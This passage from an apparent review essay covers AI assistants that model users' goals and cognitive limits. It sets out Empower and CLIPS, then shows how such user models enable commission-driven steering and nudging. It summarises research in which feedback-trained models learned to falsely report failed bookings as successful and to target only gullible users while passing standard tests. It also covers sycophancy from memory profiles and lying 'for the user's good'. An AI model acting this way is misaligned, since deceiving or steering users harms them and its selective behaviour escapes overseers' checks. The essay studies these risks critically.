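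Molinaro and colleagues propose combining asking with inference in a lasting, editable map of a person's goals, which would link smaller tasks to the larger aims they serve. The software could suggest a goal based on someone's work, but would mark it as a suggestion until the person accepted or rewrote it. This seems better than silently acting on inferred goals, at least when there is time to check. Involving the person may also help with motivation. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. However, the map would also contain a detailed record of someone's plans, which an employer might want to see.

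### Combining instructions with actions

People often give instructions while they work, and their words and actions can clarify each other. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that uses both. Its user model describes what someone with a given goal would do and say, so the assistant can infer the goal from both together. It then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost.

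Suppose someone in a kitchen asks for "the knife" when there is a bread knife and a chef's knife. They are equally likely to be making toast or a salad, so based on the request alone, each knife has a 50% chance of being the one they want. But they have just walked to the vegetable drawer, which they would do with probability 0.8 for a salad and 0.1 for toast. This raises the probability that they want the chef's knife to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. If the wrong knife would delay them by 20 seconds, bringing only the chef's knife has an expected delay of 2.2 seconds. If bringing both knives takes only one extra second, the assistant should do that.

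In experiments, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than the alternatives, drew conclusions similar to people's, and gave help that led to more efficient plans. It would need further work to handle many possible goals and kinds of help. It doesn't ask questions yet, but its developers suggest that it could plan them by considering what each answer would reveal. One user model would then combine instructions, actions and answers to its questions.

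### Helping without inferring a goal

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, take the opposite approach with Empower, a way to train coding assistants that aims to increase what a programmer can do next, whatever the programmer wants. In this context, empowerment means how much influence a person's actions have on the future. One way to measure it is

empowerment = H(next action) − H(next action | future)

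It is high when the person could plausibly do many different things and the outcome depends on which one they do.

An assistant might have to book a hotel for a tourist whose tastes it doesn't know. The tourist can reach two sights from one hotel and eight from the other. If the tourist is equally likely to pick any sight within reach, the empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit at the first hotel and log₂ 8 = 3 bits at the second. The assistant books the second hotel without asking anything.

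In programming, people have little empowerment while they type boilerplate, the routine code that many programs share, because anyone could predict what comes next. A good assistant would write this code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train one, Ellis and colleagues do the following:

1. They take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. A language model calculates how probable the rest of the program is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
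3. They keep the longest continuation for which −log₂ p(continuation) is less than a threshold η.
4. They train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Nobody has to rate any suggestions. The method assumes that a programmer would accept the text that the program's author wrote.

The threshold determines how many decisions the assistant makes. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and the fourth is a real choice with a probability of 0.2. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.18. With η = 0.32, which Ellis and colleagues used in simulations, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80, so it stops before the choice. With η = 4, which they used with real people, the minimum is about 0.06, so the continuation includes the choice but would stop before another one like it. The assistant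 that real people used had therefore learned to make some decisions for them.

### How well Empower worked

Eighteen people each tried the assistant on one of two programming problems. They first worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. The second assistant was the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B, without the training and with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

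| | Empower | Untrained model with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

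Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. People ignored or rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant, and they accepted fewer from Empower in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. They seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether it helped anyone solve the problem. They also did not compare it with an assistant that infers goals, so the study is not evidence that assistants work better without inferring them.

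In the simulated test, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
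| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

Empower did best in every row. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over ordinary training, but only one row, with Llama models in both roles, comes close to that. The average gain across the three assistants is still large, at about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The paper has no results for the simulated programmers working without an assistant, so some of the gain may come from giving them fewer bad suggestions to accept.

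Ellis and colleagues also scored each correct program by the effort it took:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 scores 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82. Empower also had the highest scores on this measure. The formula applies the same penalty for reading to everyone, whereas Zhu and colleagues infer how hard each person finds it to check a proposal.

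### What Empower still assumes about people

Empower still relies on a user model, though it does not explicitly estimate theY individual user's goal. The language model that calculates the probabilities is a rather generic model of what programmers write. Its only input is the code so far, and the programs it scored during training came from another language model instead of from people. The assistant's instructions even include trying to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be.

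The method can therefore fail when someone wants something unusual. If most programs sort a list from smallest to largest, the language model will assign that order a high probability, and the assistant may write it for a programmer who wanted the reverse. The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and stop at a choice that hardly matters, such as a variable name, which is difficult to predict but usually makes no difference to what the program does. The method doesn't separate these choices from important ones because it replaces empowerment with H(next action), an upper limit that ignores how much the outcome depends on the choice.

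Writing predictable text may also be less useful outside programming. In the Minecraft experiments, an assistant that did what the player was about to do anyway saved almost no effort. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, and everyday code may be harder to predict.

More broadly, this approach assumes that people benefit from having more options. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's utility function, but empowerment can increase without making the person better off. For example, a tourist who came to sit on the beach would be better served by the hotel beside it than by the hotel near eight sights. Similarly, someone who wants to submit a paper tonight needs help ruling options out.

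More options also don't help people who don't notice them. A free bus pass would let the tourist who never considers distant places reach distant museums, but that tourist would still go to the gallery. The version of empowerment that Ellis and colleagues start from depends on how the person actually behaves, so an accurate calculation would show that the pass makes no difference. The assistant could only make that calculation if it knew that this tourist overlooks distant places.

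## How a model of a person's limits can be misused

An assistant that knows a tourist never considers distant places can suggest a distant museum the tourist would love. It can also leave the museum out and sell the tourist a ticket to a nearby gallery instead. Both uses rely on the same user model, because predicting how someone will react to advice helps anyone who wants a particular reaction. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that an assistant built with their method could use its user model to weaken the person's control.

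### Steering with the acceptance rule

Leaving out later steps, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant looks for the advice *a′* with the highest

expected payoff = the sum over actions *a* of p(person does *a* | *a′*, goals, limits) × payoff(*a*)

In the original design, the payoff is the person's own utility. A company that wanted to sell something would only have to replace that utility with its own commission, and could leave the user model and the search unchanged.

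The person in the earlier advice example values a gallery at 0.4, a park at 0.3 and a market at 0.2. They are poor at finding good options (β₁ = 2) but good at comparing them (β₂ = 20). Suppose only the park pays a commission.

| Suggestion | Goes to gallery | Goes to park | Goes to market | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.31 |
| Gallery (best for the person) | 96% | 4% | under 1% | 0.40 |
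| Park (best for the company) | 35% | 61% | 3% | 0.33 |

When the assistant suggests the park, the chance of a commission nearly doubles. The person still does slightly better than with no advice, but gets less than a quarter of the benefit of honest advice. Someone who checks only whether the assistant helps would not notice this loss.

If the market paid the commission instead, this person would be a poor target, because they would usually recognise the market as the worst of the three. Someone with a lower β₂ would be easier to persuade, so an assistant's estimate of β₂ could also be used to pick out the people worth steering.

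An assistant that plans ahead can steer a person more subtly. An anchored tourist refuses places far from the current route, so an assistant that plans two suggestions ahead could first recommend a harmless café that brings the route closer to a shop that pays commission. An assistant that profits from a limit also has a reason to leave it in place, since a tourist who learns to consider more distant places becomes harder to steer.

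### Optimal nudging

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* explains that nudges work because people have limited time and information and rely on predictable shortcuts that others can exploit.

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) show in *Optimal nudging* how to compute a nudge from a user model. In their model, every step of thinking takes effort. People gather information while they expect it to improve their choice by enough to justify the effort, then pick the option that looks best. A nudge makes some of the information easier to get, and a program searches for the nudge that works best by a standard the designer chooses.

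The paper gives three such standards: how likely the person is to pick one particular option (the standard a seller would want), how good their choice is for them, and how good it is after subtracting the effort of thinking. Callaway and colleagues used the third in their experiment, but point out that switching to either of the others is trivial.

This kind of steering doesn't require lies. Suppose option A scores 100 on one feature and 40 on another, while option B scores 80 on both, and people expect any unseen score to be 75. If a website shows only A's 100, A seems to average 87.5 and B 75, so someone who looks no further picks A, although B is better. Showing only A's 40 would have led them to pick B.

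Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people online for a game with small real payments. In each round, participants chose one of six options whose payoff depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many of the possible payoffs were hidden, and revealing one cost up to four points. Revealing them all would have cost 36 points on average, and the program could reduce the costs by a total of six points.

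Participants earned an average of 89.66 points per round after costs when the program chose which costs to reduce, compared with 81.55 when the reductions were random. With the program's reductions, they also spent less on revealing payoffs (3.48 points instead of 3.99), so they chose better with less effort. Both differences were significant.

The program had information that an assistant would usually lack, namely the value of every hidden payoff and the fact that everyone wanted points. It also used one model of thinking for all participants, so the experiment does not show what tailoring the nudge to an individual would add.

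A 2023 follow-up compared the method with a simple rule. According to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), participants played 30 rounds with five baskets of five prizes, and saw six of the prize values at the start. Three of these were always random, and the other three were either random, the most extreme values, or chosen by the user model. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) report average earnings of 163 points with only random values, 170 with the extreme values and 175 with the user model's choices. The user model helped, but showing the extreme values achieved more than half of its gain over random values.

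Cherep and colleagues also report that, among people in the same line of experiments, a simpler nudge, making a basket the default, raised the share who chose it from 51% to 88%. Average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points because the rule for picking defaults tended to pick good baskets. When the game highlighted a row that was not the most informative, another simple nudge, 57% of people still looked there first. These experiments show that people can be led to better choices, but they are only indirect evidence about harmful steering, which would require a designer with a different aim.

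Handing the choice to an AI agent does not reliably avoid nudges. Cherep and colleagues tested 14 language models and found that most were more sensitive to nudges than people were, although some of the stronger reasoning models were about as sensitive.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

A company can end up with an assistant that exploits people's weaknesses without building a user model or intending to manipulate anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs up from simulated users. The conversations included requests for personal advice, political questions and bookings that failed because of a technical error. The program simulating the user could give a thumbs up to answers that were bad for the user, such as encouragement of a harmful habit.

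The models behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training they learned to give such answers. In the booking task, they learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible. A short background description portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them. The result held even when the description did not call them gullible.

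Giving harmful answers only to susceptible users can raise the average reward even if they are just 2% of users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good answer earns 0.5 from an ordinary user and 0 from a susceptible one, while a harmful answer earns −1 from an ordinary user and 1 from a susceptible one. Good answers for everyone earn an average of 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, and harmful answers for everyone earn −0.96. Giving harmful answers only to susceptible users earns 0.49 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51, which is slightly more than good answers for everyone, and the reward includes no penalty for doing this.

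The same selectivity makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is a kind of person, and they suggest that an assistant's stored memory of a user could serve as a trigger.

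Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

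Another language model simulated all the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward such answers. They also explain that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them. It does have some information about a user, especially if a profile is stored.

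### Do stored profiles make assistants more flattering?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 people asked a chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then had five language models give personal advice without this history, with it, or with a memory profile distilled from it. They used another language model to judge the answers, and counted an answer as overly agreeable if it found no fault with the user.

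Memory profiles increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Agreement can be appropriate, since sometimes the user has done nothing wrong.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement only when the situation did not justify it, such as when a model accepted a false claim. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented people. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised unjustified agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any personal conversation in the model's context, rather than from knowing the particular user.

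Jain and colleagues found that two models slanted political explanations towards a participant's views only when they could infer those views accurately. In those cases, participants' ratings of how well the explanations reflected their views rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. A more accurate user model could therefore make this slant worse.

*OP-Bench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which assistants with a memory confirm that they remember something that is not in their records. A user who half remembers an appointment might take this as proof that the appointment is real.

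It is less clear how much flattery comes from what people reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable answer. In one collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%. But these averages could hide a minority who are susceptible to flattery, and a small minority was enough in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

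Flattery is also different from persuasion. These studies measured what the models wrote and how users rated it, not whether a profile made the models better at changing anyone's mind.

### Does a shared goal remove the reason to deceive?

In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's true goal instead of their approval. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive. In their Minecraft game, tricking the player into believing the house is finished would earn no reward, because the reward comes from comparing the blocks with the blueprint.

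This works in training because the program has the blueprint. With real people, nobody can give the assistant the true score, so it has to act on the goal it has inferred, and this can go wrong. For example, the museum is worth 2 more than the gallery to the tourist who stays nearby because they overlook distant places, but 8 less than the gallery to the one who stays nearby because they dislike walking.

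The assistant can ask "have you considered the museum?", or it can falsely claim that the gallery is closed. Assume that the false claim sends everyone to the museum. The honest question persuades 88% of those who overlook distant places and almost nobody who dislikes walking. If a fraction *s* of tourists dislike walking, the average gains are

honest question: about 1.76 × (1 − *s*)

false claim: 2 × (1 − *s*) − 8 × *s*

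Lying has the higher expected reward when *s* is below about 3%. An assistant that is suitably unsure about what people want will ask, but one that has wrongly ruled out a dislike of walking will lie, taking away the tourist's chance to correct the mistake.

Even if the assistant is right that everyone would enjoy the museum, the lie still scores higher because it prevents the occasional poor choice. An assistant that shares people's goals has no reason to deceive them for its own gain, but it may still have reason to deceive them for what it believes is their own good. To discourage such lies, the designer would have to include the value people place on honesty in the utility function. Williams and colleagues provide some support for this concern. In their written reasoning, the models they studied almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being, though such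 reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The defence also depends on the assistant being unable to change the goal, which Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition fixes at the start. A fixed goal suits a blueprint, but people's tastes change. Suppose the museum is sold out and the assistant talks a tourist who loves museums into preferring galleries. The gallery is worth 0 by the tourist's taste that morning, but 2 by their taste that evening. An assistant scored on the evening's taste gains by changing what people want. Scoring it on the morning's taste removes this incentive, but would also penalise it for helping a designer discover a better idea. Assistance games of this kind don't settle which taste should count.

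Nor can the defence restrain a company that chooses a different reward.

### What the safeguards can do

De Peuter and Kaski argue that an assistant that advises instead of acting has to be understandable, because it must convince the person. But an adviser with a user model can search for whatever will convince the person, even if it isn't a good reason. Advice also protects people only if they reject bad suggestions. Cherep and colleagues report experiments in which people accepted 35% of random suggestions made before they had chosen and 25% of those made afterwards, and their earnings did not fall. Those players could pay a small fee to check a basket's value, whereas the users in the simulated booking task could not see that the booking had failed.

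**Telling people about the influence.** Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) asked people to complete a hypothetical form, with default answers, about their medical care if they became too ill to decide. The researchers told participants about the defaults either before or after they filled it in, and let them revise their choices. The defaults still influenced their choices. Loewenstein and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that nudges need not rely on deceit. But it also means that a notice may do little to protect people from a nudge that works against them.

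Letting people edit their profile may not protect them from being steered. Shaikh and colleagues let users change, delete or add statements in a General User Model. They tested whether the statements were accurate and the suggestions useful, but not whether editing protects against steering. Correcting false statements doesn't prevent misuse, because a true one such as "is easily distracted" is useful to someone who wants to distract the person. Deleting the profile may not be enough either if the assistant still has the user's conversations. In Jain and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had those conversations, even though the memory profile had no significant effect.

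Shaikh and colleagues designed the system so that personal data could stay on the user's computer, but their prototype ran its language model on secure servers. Local storage would make it harder for outsiders to collect profiles, and the privacy filter limits what goes into them. Neither safeguard controls what an assistant that already has access uses the profile for. Other apps can also query the profile, so a shopping app could learn about someone's weaknesses without copying the whole record.

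Callaway and colleagues point out that their method requires the designer to state what a nudge is for, which could let people choose how they want to be nudged, though they did not test this. An explicit user model would also make an audit possible. An auditor could run the same search with the person's own utility as the payoff and compare the result with the assistant's advice. In the example with the commission, the search would recommend the gallery, and the company would have to explain why its assistant suggested the park. The audit would still depend on the inferred utility being right. Auditing a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained would be much harder, because it had no separate user model or objective to inspect.
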